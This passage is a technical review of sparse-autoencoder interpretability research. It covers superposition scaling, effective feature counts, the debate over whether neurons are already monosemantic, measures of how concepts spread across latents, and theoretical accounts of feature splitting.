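Token frequencies in real text have an α close to 1. Weak superposition would therefore make the loss fall very slowly as the model dimension m grows, while strong superposition would give an exponent of about 1. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for the open models, after allowing for the part of the loss that does not depend on model size. They also derived 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for Chinchilla, a family of models that Google DeepMind used to study scaling. At an exponent of 0.91, doubling the dimension removes 47% of the loss that depends on size, compared with 50% at an exponent of 1.

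These figures fit strong superposition much better than weak superposition, but other mechanisms could contribute. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and extra layers also reduce the loss. Liu and colleagues suppose that the effects of width and depth shrink at similar rates, but they did not measure them separately. They also mention a theory that predicts 1/m scaling without superposition, though they consider it relevant mainly to networks with spare capacity. In that theory, many parts of a network perform the same task with independent noise, which averages out. Their analysis treats tokens as the features, so we can't use it to count the more abstract features stored in the middle layers.

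### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to count the features in a layer from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They add up each latent's values over a sample of text, divide by the total for all latents to get its share pᵢ, and calculate the number of "effective features":

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

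Four latents with equal shares count as 4, while four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 2.6. By this definition, a layer is in superposition if F is larger than its number of neurons. F is better understood as a count in which rare and weak latents matter less than as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, which is how Bereska and colleagues describe it. Four independent features need four dimensions however unequal their shares are.

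The researchers tested the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 dimensions. F values from the autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the toy models' weights. The measure can also indicate that there is no superposition. In small transformers that reverse or sort sequences, F started well below the number of dimensions. The researchers then compressed the models until the number of dimensions had fallen to about F, which was 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. Compressing them further lowered F as well, and performance eventually collapsed. The features in these tasks are probably not sparse enough to share dimensions.

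Another experiment separated superposition from polysemanticity. Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, can make neurons more polysemantic because the network spreads each feature over several neurons in case some are switched off. But dropout reduced F by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the extra copies leave less space for other features.

For one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the paper gives F as 5,600 in its text but as 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, in a graph caption. Even the lower figure would mean heavy superposition if the latents matched the model's features. But F depends on the autoencoder. In a test on a network with 64 neurons, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F to compare networks under identical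 settings. The method can't yet give the absolute number of features, which is needed to tell whether a model has more features than dimensions.

### The argument that neurons are already clean

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" on 15 October 2026. He had co-written a 2020 paper that helped to popularise the idea of polysemantic neurons, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The paper's best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description, which says the neuron responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

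Cammarata now argues that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, bullet-train noses and pool-table corners also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

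The essay's general explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and branches into related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired mainly on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again. In recursive generalization, features share a neuron because they have something in common, whereas in superposition unrelated features share one because they rarely occur together. If recursive generalization is what happens, a sparse autoencoder that divides such a neuron's activity among several latents may be splitting what functions as a single feature in the network.

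Cammarata supports this with two new audits of language models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports the old and new results for GPT-2 XL, and the newsletter thezvi quotes the figures for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model. A neuron's "poles" are its positive and negative sides, counted separately.

| Year | Model | Sample | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
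| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A short written explanation accounts for over half the variance in the neuron's activity | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, preliminary audit | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

Another 7% or so of the Qwen3-32B poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet explain 2–4%. thezvi notes that both the standard and the tools changed between the 1.7% result and the 70% or 90% results, so the rise is not a like-for-like improvement. Random sampling matters much less, adding an uncertainty of only about 4 percentage points either way with 500 neurons. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper.

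Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and worked with Gurnee on the 2023 study, replied that the essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its standard for a single meaning is too loose, and IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. For example, the history of the "iy" neuron may connect "iy" to "do it yourself", but every "do it yourself" would be a false positive in a probe for the letters "iy".

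A loose standard is a problem because people are good at finding connections. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, invents a neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, all of which Italy produces. The example illustrates that a list that looks random can have a theme, but also how easily people could find one where none exists. Researchers could test this by mixing meanings from different neurons into artificial groups and asking judges, who don't know which groups are real, to find what unites each one. If the judges succeed as often with the artificial groups as with the real ones, the 90% figure means little.

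Even a strict audit of main jobs could miss superposition. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's concern that a neuron with a harmless meaning could play a different part in combination with others. In the "social security" example, the sum of three neurons carries information that none of them carries reliably alone. The audit's average may also hide differences between layers. If all the Qwen3-32B poles without one main job were in the first quarter of the layers, they would make up about 40% of the poles there. Cammarata's results for large models and the 2023 findings for early layers of small ones could then both be right.

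### Readable neurons and the residual stream

Cammarata's audits cover MLP neurons, but researchers train most dictionaries on the residual stream. They can't audit the residual stream in the same way because its individual coordinates need not mean anything.

Readable neurons would, if anything, make superposition in the residual stream more likely. Each MLP neuron adds its output to the residual stream along a fixed direction. Gurnee and colleagues count about 12,000 MLP neurons in Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. If most of those neurons had distinct meanings, the model would be adding thousands of separate signals to a space with room for only 512 perpendicular directions. However, later layers might use only a few hundred combinations of these signals, and some neurons may cancel what others have added, so this doesn't prove that the residual stream uses superposition.

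Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of Cammarata's company, Goodfire, also distinguishes the two cases in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects the residual stream to need a tool that recovers subspaces of several dimensions. If Cammarata is right, researchers may be able to study MLP layers without a sparse autoencoder, but will still need some way to separate the features in the residual stream.

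## Concentrated, spread and unresolved concepts

Ideally, a sparse autoencoder would give each concept one latent. In practice, a dictionary can treat a concept in at least six ways:

| Outcome | What happens on tokens with the concept |
|---|---|
| Concentrated | One latent fires on nearly all of them and on little else |
| Union | Different latents fire in different contexts and together cover the concept |
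| Sum | Several latents fire together, each also fires on other things, and only their weighted sum picks out the concept |
| Incomplete | One latent fires on most of them but is silent on a recognisable part |
| Mixed | One latent fires on them and on another concept, and the other latents don't help to tell the two apart |
| Missing | No latent or weighted sum of latents distinguishes them from other tokens |

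A concept is spread if it is a union or a sum, and unresolved if it is mixed or missing. The categories can overlap. For example, an incomplete concept is also a union if other latents fire in the gaps.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives simple examples of feature splitting and feature absorption. In feature splitting, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks together cover punctuation, but there is no latent for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, a latent for numbers stops firing on dates and percentages once those have latents of their own, so it no longer covers all numbers.

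Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make these descriptions precise by treating a concept as the set C of inputs to which it applies. Latent i also has a set, Nᵢ, which contains the inputs on which it fires. Several latents together define the intersection of their sets, where all of them fire. A latent or an intersection can match C at three levels:

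- Detection means that it fires on all of C. It may fire elsewhere too, so a latent that fired on all text would detect every concept.
- Separation means that it fires on all of C and on nothing else in the data.
- Approximation means that it also excludes activations that never occur in the data, to within a chosen error.

The separation error is the share of inputs that belong to exactly one of C and the latent's set, Nᵢ. Splitting replaces one broad set with several nearly disjoint sets whose union is about the same. A gap is the part of C outside Nᵢ.

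### Unions and sums

Suppose 1,000 tokens in a sample are numbers. Latent A fires on 700 of them and on 100 other tokens, which gives it a precision of 0.875, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.78. Two narrower latents, for dates and percentages, fire on 260 of the numbers that A misses and on nothing else. If we count a token as a number whenever any of the three latents fires, we find 960 numbers and still have 100 false positives. Precision rises to 0.91, recall to 0.96 and F1 to 0.93.

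Suppose that three other latents all fire on the 1,000 tokens of a different concept, and that each also fires on its own separate set of 1,500 other tokens. A single latent has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.4, so its F1 is 0.57. Counting every token on which any of the three fires lowers precision further, because it includes all 4,500 false positives. But if each latent outputs 1 when it fires, the sum is 3 on the concept and at most 1 everywhere else, so a cut-off of 2 separates the concept perfectly. The three "social security" neurons worked in much the same way.

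| Rule | F1 for the union | F1 for the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latent | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Any of the three fires | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| All three fire | 0 | 1 |

Both concepts need three latents but different remedies. For a union, researchers can treat the latents as one, or train a dictionary that has a broad latent alongside the narrow ones. Treating a sum's latents as one would produce the worst detector in its column. Researchers instead need labelled examples to fit the weights and the cut-off, and they could also use those examples to fit a probe to the raw activation.

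The difference also matters for editing. Setting the union's three latents to zero affects 960 numbers and 100 other tokens, while doing the same to the sum affects 4,500 tokens unrelated to the concept.

Some concepts need a sum of latents because of where they lie. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. If a model places activations along a line from 0 to 10 and a concept occupies the stretch from 4 to 6, no single boundary can isolate it. A latent that fires above 4 and another that fires below 6 can together isolate the concept, although each fires on many other inputs. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU latent can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can divide the whole concept from everything else. An intersection of latents can separate it only if no other activation lies inside the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or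 holes that contains it.

In a test with artificial concepts in two dimensions, the best ReLU latent for a concept surrounded by others had an F1 of 0.41 in one dictionary, while seven latents together reached 0.89. A single latent could isolate a concept at the edge, and in some dictionaries one did, with an F1 of 1. In another dictionary, the best latent for the same concept scored 0.48, and it took three to reach nearly 1. So a concept may need several latents because of its position or because training produced a poor set of boundaries.

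The intersection of two latents can also pick out a concept in real text that neither latent represents alone. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, one latent fired on forms of "add" and another on verbs related to sorting. Both fired on "add", "insert" and "delete". Zhang and colleagues could describe 31% of the intersections they tested with a reasonably accurate rule, but some of the others seemed to have no meaning.

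### What the usual measures miss

The F1 of the best single latent is the most direct measure of concentration, but it depends on how strongly a latent must fire to count as active. For example, when Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its value was above 5.

A latent can also score high on a concept by tracking something correlated with it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) scored latents by AUC, the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One latent reached 0.82 at distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop. Another reached about 0.99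 on each of three news topics, apparently because it tracked the length of the text.

A k-sparse probe on latents can detect concepts that are spread across several latents. Researchers usually choose the k latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then fit a classifier to those latents alone. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes a benchmark that does this for 35 tasks with k = 1, 2 and 5. We can look for the k at which the probe performs nearly as well as a probe on the raw activation. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that performance rose with k on almost all of their 113 datasets, in most cases smoothly. The number of latents a concept needs therefore depends on how closely we require the sparse probe to match the raw-activation probe.

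A union and a sum can also have the same k. In the examples above, k is 3 for both, and a probe that gives each latent a weight of 1 detects the union with a cut-off of 0.5 and the sum with a cut-off of 2. To tell them apart, we have to check how often the latents fire together on the concept's tokens. They never do in this union and always do in this sum. A poor score at k = 1 doesn't show that the concept is missing either. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses one-latent probes to look for known concepts, but also argues that larger dictionaries may learn narrower, composed concepts because this improves sparsity.

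Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measure spread without fitting a probe. In *AlignSAE*, they average each latent's activation over a concept's examples and convert the averages into shares. They calculate an effective number of latents from these shares, using the same entropy formula that Bereska and colleagues used to count a layer's features, and also report the largest share.

These measures don't distinguish a union from a sum either. Four latents have equal shares if each fires on a different quarter of the examples, or if all four always fire together at the same strength. The count also includes latents that fire on every input, whether or not the concept is present.

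Researchers can also compare a probe's direction with the dictionary's decoder directions. If its cosine similarity with one of them is near 1, the dictionary has a latent for the direction that the probe reads. If the probe's direction is an equal mixture of four perpendicular decoder directions, its cosine with each is 0.5. Small cosines mean little, because a large dictionary offers many chances of a coincidental match. In 512 dimensions, the most similar of 16,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.18 with the probe's direction.

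A low cosine similarity between the probe and the decoder directions is also weak evidence that the autoencoder has no latent for the concept. The probe learns a direction for reading a feature out, while the decoder learns the direction that represents it, and Garg and colleagues showed that the two can be almost perpendicular. Comparing the probe with the encoder weights avoids this mismatch because both are readouts, but two quite different readouts can still produce similar outputs on real data.

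### The separability score

These measures all start from a concept and look for latents. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) start from the latents and measure how well each one distinguishes between concepts. For each concept, they first took the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured how many of these units all the concepts shared. For parts of speech (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), the overlap was about 38% for the coordinates of Gemma 2 2B's activations and about 18% for a dictionary with 16,000 latents.

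This overlap treats a unit as shared even if its values differ clearly from one concept to another. A latent might take values around 10 on nouns and around 50 on verbs, for example, in which case its value tells us which is present. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore compare the full distributions of values. For k concepts, the score of one latent is

s = √( [H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

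Here fᵢ is the distribution of the latent's values on concept i, M is the average of the k distributions, and H is entropy in bits, which measures how unpredictable a value is. The score is 0 if all the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A latent that fires on only one of the concepts gets a score of 1 by definition. A dictionary's score is the average of its latents' scores.

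For example, suppose a latent's value is either high or low, and it is high on 80% of the tokens with one concept and 20% of the tokens with another. In the average of the two distributions, high and low are equally likely, so H(M) is 1 bit. Each distribution has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, so the score is √(1 − 0.72), or about 0.53.

The results for Gemma 2 2B cover five sets of labels:

| Representation | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia categories | Named entities |
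|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16,000 latents, L0 of 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 16,000 latents, L0 of 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 of 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 of 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |

Every dictionary scores higher than the original activation on all five sets, as does a dictionary for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Sparsity seems to matter at least as much as width, because the narrow dictionary with an L0 of 116 scores higher than the wide one with an L0 of 197 on three of the five sets.

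Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts how precisely a concept can be erased. They measured precision as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. Its correlation with separability was 0.77 for methods that weaken a latent selectively and 0.66 for setting latents to zero. These figures pool two models and five sets of labels, so differences in label difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

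In all four Gemma dictionaries, setting latents to zero damaged the other parts of speech as much as the target. In the wide, sparse dictionary, however, the best selective method lowered accuracy on the target by about 41 percentage points more than on the others. Evidently, many latents that matter for nouns also matter for verbs, and only their values differ.

The separability score doesn't detect when a concept is split among many latents. If a dictionary divided sports news among 500 narrow latents that fired on no other topic, each would score 1, even though none fired on sports news in general. The score is also an average over latents, so a concept with no latent doesn't necessarily lower it. A high score is therefore good evidence that latents don't mix the chosen concepts, but it doesn't show that each concept has a latent.

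### Which concepts get their own latent

Kantamneni and colleagues tested single latents on a wide range of concepts in Gemma 2 9B, using a dictionary with about 131,000 latents. The table gives the AUC of the best latent for each concept and an automatically generated description of that latent.

| Concept | AUC | Description of the latent |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "living room" | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, particularly living rooms |
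| A place in Italy | 0.989 | Researchers and scientific authors |
| A basketball player | 0.943 | Basketball teams and players |
| A spam message | 0.907 | Text messaging |
| An actor | 0.830 | Well-known actors and film industry figures |
| A headline from the Trump era | 0.812 | Dates and percentages in political or historical text |
| A headline from the Obama era | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |
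| A question about someone's beliefs | 0.638 | Status or condition in technical or medical text |

Some descriptions are clearly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues think the second latent actually responds to Italian things. The latents for the two presidencies probably respond to an accidental pattern in the headlines.

The activations can contain the information needed to detect a concept even when its score in the table is low. A probe on the raw activation scored 0.987 on the Trump-era headlines and 0.999 on spam, well above the best latents. Even the best score in the table depends on how we define the concept. Translating the test sentences into French lowered the AUC of the "living room" latent from 0.999 to 0.64, because the latent does not fire on the French phrase. The latent is concentrated for the English phrase but incomplete for the idea of a living room.

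Scripts and codes also tend to be easy to isolate. Bricken and colleagues compared several latents in their one-layer model with simple rules for recognising a type of text. The correlation was 0.8 for DNA sequences, 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The base64 figure is low largely because the rule also matched another kind of code, which had its own latent. DNA had only one latent, but Hebrew had a second for the token that begins most Hebrew characters, and base64 had two others, one of them for single digits.

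These examples suggest several properties that might predict whether a concept gets its own latent.

Higher **frequency** seems to help a concept get a latent, but it can also spread the concept over many. Very rare concepts may get no latent, and the toy models showed that the model may not even store them, though Arabic script is rare in the training text and still has a fairly clean latent. "The", one of the most common words in English, has over a hundred latents for different contexts in one of Bricken and colleagues' wider dictionaries. A common concept gives an autoencoder more opportunities to reduce its loss by using specialised latents.

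A concept should be easier to isolate if it is **independent** of other concepts. Yang and colleagues point out that a person's employer and the city where they work are correlated, so training a dictionary does little to separate them. In images, the dependence is between neighbouring patches. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that ordinary autoencoders treat each patch separately, although an object extends over many patches. Different latents then represent different parts of the object, and the map of where a latent fires has holes. An autoencoder designed for this dependence recovered the known concepts in synthetic data more reliably, which supports the explanation.

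**Place in a hierarchy** matters because a narrow concept lies entirely inside a broad one. Zhang and colleagues examined 58,104 pairs of prefixes, such as "s" and "st", in 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. For each prefix, they chose the latent that was active on the fewest tokens while still covering at least 70% of the tokens starting with that prefix. The longer prefix's set was properly nested inside the shorter prefix's set in 0.8% of pairs. In 39%, both prefixes had the same latent.

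**Abstraction** fits the table above, where a fixed phrase does best and a question about beliefs does worst. But abstract concepts also tend to have more varied examples and less certain labels. For instance, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that "politician" needed all eight of the latents they tried on a dataset of historical figures. A probe on the raw activation reached an AUC of only 0.75 on that dataset, but 0.98 on another set of people labelled as politicians or not, so the difficulty lies partly in the examples.

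### Spread relative to the dictionary and the labels

Yang and colleagues show how much the dictionary matters. They trained GPT-2 to answer six kinds of question about 1,000 invented people, such as where each person was born. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, each kind of question was spread over an effective number of hundreds to thousands of latents, and the largest latent's share was close to zero. They then continued training the autoencoder with labels, reserving one latent for each kind of question. In the sixth layer, the correct reserved latent was the most active of the six on every test question and on 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording.

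The contrast in effective numbers is less dramatic than it looks, because the supervised dictionary's count includes only the six reserved latents and so can't exceed 6. But the reserved latents also let the researchers control the model's answers: strengthening a different one made GPT-2 answer the corresponding question correctly about 85% of the time. The model was the same throughout, so the ordinary dictionary's failure to concentrate these concepts doesn't show that GPT-2's own representation of them is scattered. The supervised dictionary doesn't show that GPT-2 has six separate features either, since the labels imposed that arrangement.

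Whether a single latent is the best way to identify a concept also depends on the type of autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues searched for the best latents for ten classes of images and five review ratings. Among ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the 15 concepts were easiest to identify with several latents. When the search included TopK autoencoders, 12 of the 15 reached their best score with a single TopK latent. A TopK latent outputs zero when enough other latents have higher values, so the boundary between inputs that activate it and inputs that don't can be more complicated than a flat one.

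Changing the labels can affect F1 as much as changing the dictionary. In the example with 1,000 numbers, if a researcher decides that dates and percentages don't count as numbers, this removes the 260 tokens covered by the narrow latents. Latent A then fires on 700 of the 740 remaining numbers and on the same 100 other tokens. Its F1 rises from 0.78 to 0.91 with no change to the model or the dictionary.

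Zhang and colleagues found a case of this mismatch when they looked for latents that match the first letter of a token. Only 5% of dictionary-letter combinations had a close match. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to respond to a "b" somewhere near the start of a token. If the language model uses a feature for "b near the start", the latent is correct and has a poor F1 only because the researcher tested it against the first letter. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about Cammarata's neuron for cats and cars, which is mixed if the labels are "cat" and "car" but may be concentrated if the label is a V shape.

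## Feature splitting, in which one concept is divided among several latents

Feature splitting often appears when a dictionary gets wider. One of the main examples from Bricken and colleagues, who named it, is base64. Their dictionary of 512 latents has a single base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents, three latents together cover those tokens, and with 16,384 latents there are many more.

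Of the three latents, one fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it fires strongly on "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The examples that activate it most strongly contain stretches that decode into ordinary text, unlike those for the other two latents.

Bricken and colleagues think the finer features in the wider dictionary are ones the model really has. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would return, and that the model stores similar ones close together. A narrow dictionary would then have one latent for each cluster of similar features. Alternatively, the model may have one feature for base64 and others, such as "digit", that it also uses elsewhere. A wide dictionary would then have a latent for "digit in base64" only because combining the two features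 in one latent lowers the loss. Shi and colleagues point out that either case could produce the finer latents.

### Two models with the same activations

The activations may not show whether a model has separate features for base64 letters and base64 digits, or a shared base64 feature combined with features for letters and digits. Suppose the model has separate features along (0.8, 0.6) for base64 letters and (0.8, −0.6) for base64 digits, each with a value of 5. The activations are then (4, 3) for letters and (4, −3) for digits. They would be the same if the model instead represented "base64" along (1, 0) with a value of 4, and added 3 along (0, 1) for a letter or along (0, −1) for a digit.

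The table gives the loss on a base64 letter for three dictionaries, using an L1 penalty with λ = 1.

| Dictionary | Latent values | Squared error | L1 penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad latent for base64 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| A broad latent, plus one for letters and one for digits | 4 and 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| One latent for base64 letters and one for base64 digits | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The two narrow latents have the lowest loss, whichever features the model has. If the model also marked letters outside base64, there would be activations at (0, 3), which would be evidence for a separate letter feature. But a wide dictionary could add a latent for those activations and keep the combined latents.

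The narrow latents do better here because their directions differ. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes a split in which the new latents all keep the old latent's direction and divide its inputs among themselves. On every token, the total contribution, the penalty and the number of active latents stay the same, so the loss doesn't change. A split lowers the loss only if the new directions fit their own tokens better than the old one did.

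Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a similar ambiguity in GPT-2 Small. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Using labels, they built one dictionary with separate directions for the names and their order, and another with a direction for each name in each position. The second can match the first by adding half of the order direction to the direction for each of the two names, and in practice their reconstructions were almost identical.

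### The case for finer features

Bricken and colleagues' best evidence is that the narrower latents raise the probability of different words. In the dictionary of 512 latents, a latent for "the" in mathematical text promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", while one for "the" in abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". The latents don't form a neat tree, because some merge as others split.

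They also give a reason to suspect that the artefact is sometimes the broad latent, not the specific ones it splits into. The narrow dictionary has latents that fire on every occurrence of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. The model can learn what usually follows "P" without using its MLP layer, so a feature like this would waste space there. Wider dictionaries instead have many latents for "P" in particular contexts, with different effects on the output.

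These results show that the layer distinguishes the contexts, but not that it has a separate feature for each one. For example, the base64 digit latent predicts much the same tokens as the letter latent, but gives far less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokeniser, which would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is never followed by another. That should be true in any text, so the model could get the same prediction by combining a base64 feature with a general feature for lone digits.

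### Splits with nothing behind them

Makelov and colleagues constructed data in which any fine split must be an artefact. Each data point belongs to one of two clusters in 100 dimensions, whose centres lie in opposite directions from the origin, each at a distance of 2. Every coordinate also has independent random noise with a variance of 1. A point's cluster is the only meaningful information about it, and can be identified correctly more than 95% of the time.

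The natural dictionary has two latents, one pointing at the centre of each cluster. Makelov and colleagues found the best scale and cut-off for these latents at each penalty weight, and compared them with 1,000 untrained latents whose directions were drawn at random from the same data. The random dictionary had a lower total loss at every penalty weight they tried, up to the point where the natural dictionary's latents hardly fired. Overfitting can't explain this, because they estimated the loss on unlimited data. Wide autoencoders they trained on the clusters also used many latents.

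This is because noise at right angles to the line through the two centres accounts for 99 of a data point's average squared length of 104. Two latents along that line can't reconstruct any of this noise, but 1,000 latents in random directions can reconstruct some of it. At the largest scale tested, a random latent would fire on roughly 3% of the points in its own cluster and 0.4% of those in the other, so it would look like a fragment of one cluster with no meaning of its own.

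A language model's activations are presumably less noisy than this, so the example doesn't show how many real splits are artefacts. But Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. In the sentences about Mary and John, the name to predict comes either first or second. The researchers trained autoencoders on the activations of an attention head that uses this order. The autoencoders consistently divided this two-valued attribute among ten or more latents, each of which fired on a small set of sentences with the same order. The sets hardly overlapped, and the researchers could find no clear meaning in them.

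The autoencoders used those latents for other things. Even with dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, they never had reasonably accurate latents for more than 22 of the 216 names in the role of the repeated name. The fragments were also more similar than chance would predict when the researchers changed the random seed or the training data. This matters for the base64 example too, because Bricken and colleagues cite similar latents in a second transformer as evidence for their own. A split can recur because the autoencoders are trained with the same objective on similar data, even if the model doesn't use the parts.

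GPT-2 Small doesn't seem to need ten variables for the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations for each order to get one direction per order, then replaced one direction with the other. The model's predictions matched those from a full swap of the activations more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the order works as a single variable, although it doesn't rule out finer distinctions within it. The autoencoders were trained only on sentences of this kind, so they had far less to represent than an ordinary dictionary does.

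### Why an optimal dictionary cannot keep a hierarchy

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asks which latents can appear in a dictionary that minimises the loss. He uses an L1 penalty and leaves out the encoder, so the latents can take whatever non-negative values minimise the loss.

Suppose the dictionary has a latent for "dog" and another for "labrador", and that θ is the angle between their directions. We can try to lower the loss with a small change:

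1. Tilt the labrador direction towards the dog direction by adding a small multiple ε of the dog direction to it.
2. Wherever the labrador latent has a value v, it now supplies an extra εv along the dog direction. Lower the dog latent by εv, so that the reconstruction stays the same.
3. Scale the labrador direction back to length 1. This raises the labrador latent's value by about εv cos θ.

The penalty falls by εv(1 − cos θ) in total, which is positive unless the two directions are identical. With "dog" at 4 along (1, 0) and "labrador" at 3 along (0, 1), the latent values add up to 7. For ε = 0.1, the values become 3.7 and about 3.01, which add up to 6.71. If we keep tilting the labrador latent, the dog latent reaches zero and a single latent along (0.8, 0.6) remains, with a value of 5.

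The change runs into trouble if the labrador latent sometimes fires while the dog latent is off, because the dog latent would have to become negative. Let M be the labrador latent's highest value on such tokens. We can avoid negative values by raising the dog latent by εM on every token and shifting the decoder's offset to compensate, but this adds εM to the penalty everywhere. The original pair can therefore survive only if

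M ≥ (1 − cos θ) · v̄

where v̄ is the labrador latent's average value over all tokens. Dorrell's general condition covers the whole dictionary at once. For a latent d, we list −cos θ for the angle between d and every latent. This list must lie in the convex hull of the latents' values on tokens where d is off, after dividing each value by that latent's average and subtracting 1.

All labradors are dogs, so if the dog and labrador latents are both accurate, M is 0 and the condition fails at every angle. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a latent that is active only when another is. One solution is to replace the dog latent with a latent for each breed, which is feature splitting. Another is to keep the dog latent but turn it off on labradors, which is feature absorption. Either way, the latents no longer fire together, and Dorrell proves that mutually exclusive latents with perpendicular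 directions meet the condition as long as they are all off on some tokens.

The loss of a broad latent is not evidence that the model lacks the broad feature, because an ideal dictionary would break up "dog" and "labrador" even if the model stored them as clean, separate directions.

Dorrell tested the condition on a dictionary of 24,576 latents for GPT-2 Small. Among about 14 million ordered pairs of frequently active latents, none violated it on the kind of text used for training. This is limited support, because a single token can be enough for a pair to pass. Suppose a labrador latent fires on one token in 1,000 with a value of 10, so its average is 0.01. If its direction is perpendicular to the dog latent's, the pair would satisfy the condition if the labrador latent had that value on just one token where the dog latent was off.

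The test can fail, though. When Dorrell applied the same dictionary to activations from layer 4 instead of layer 8, 146 pairs violated the condition. French text also produced violations, because a latent for foreign words in English text fired so widely on French that some grammar latents never fired without it.

### Splitting without limit

The condition above concerns small changes to existing latents. Adding latents can also lower the loss. As with the French word beginning with S, one latent that points along the sum of two others can replace both at a lower penalty. With unlimited width, the best dictionary therefore needs at most one active latent per token.

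Dorrell works out how many latents this takes. We draw rays (half-lines) from the decoder's offset until every activation lies on one, and each ray gets its own latent. When the penalty is weak, the offset is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Activations very close to the offset need no latent, because the penalty for using one would outweigh the improvement in reconstruction.

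Splitting can stop early if the data are simple enough. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on data in the shape of a cross, and only four were ever active, one for each arm. But even two features whose values vary independently produce activations in infinitely many directions. Curved features, which a later section covers, do too.

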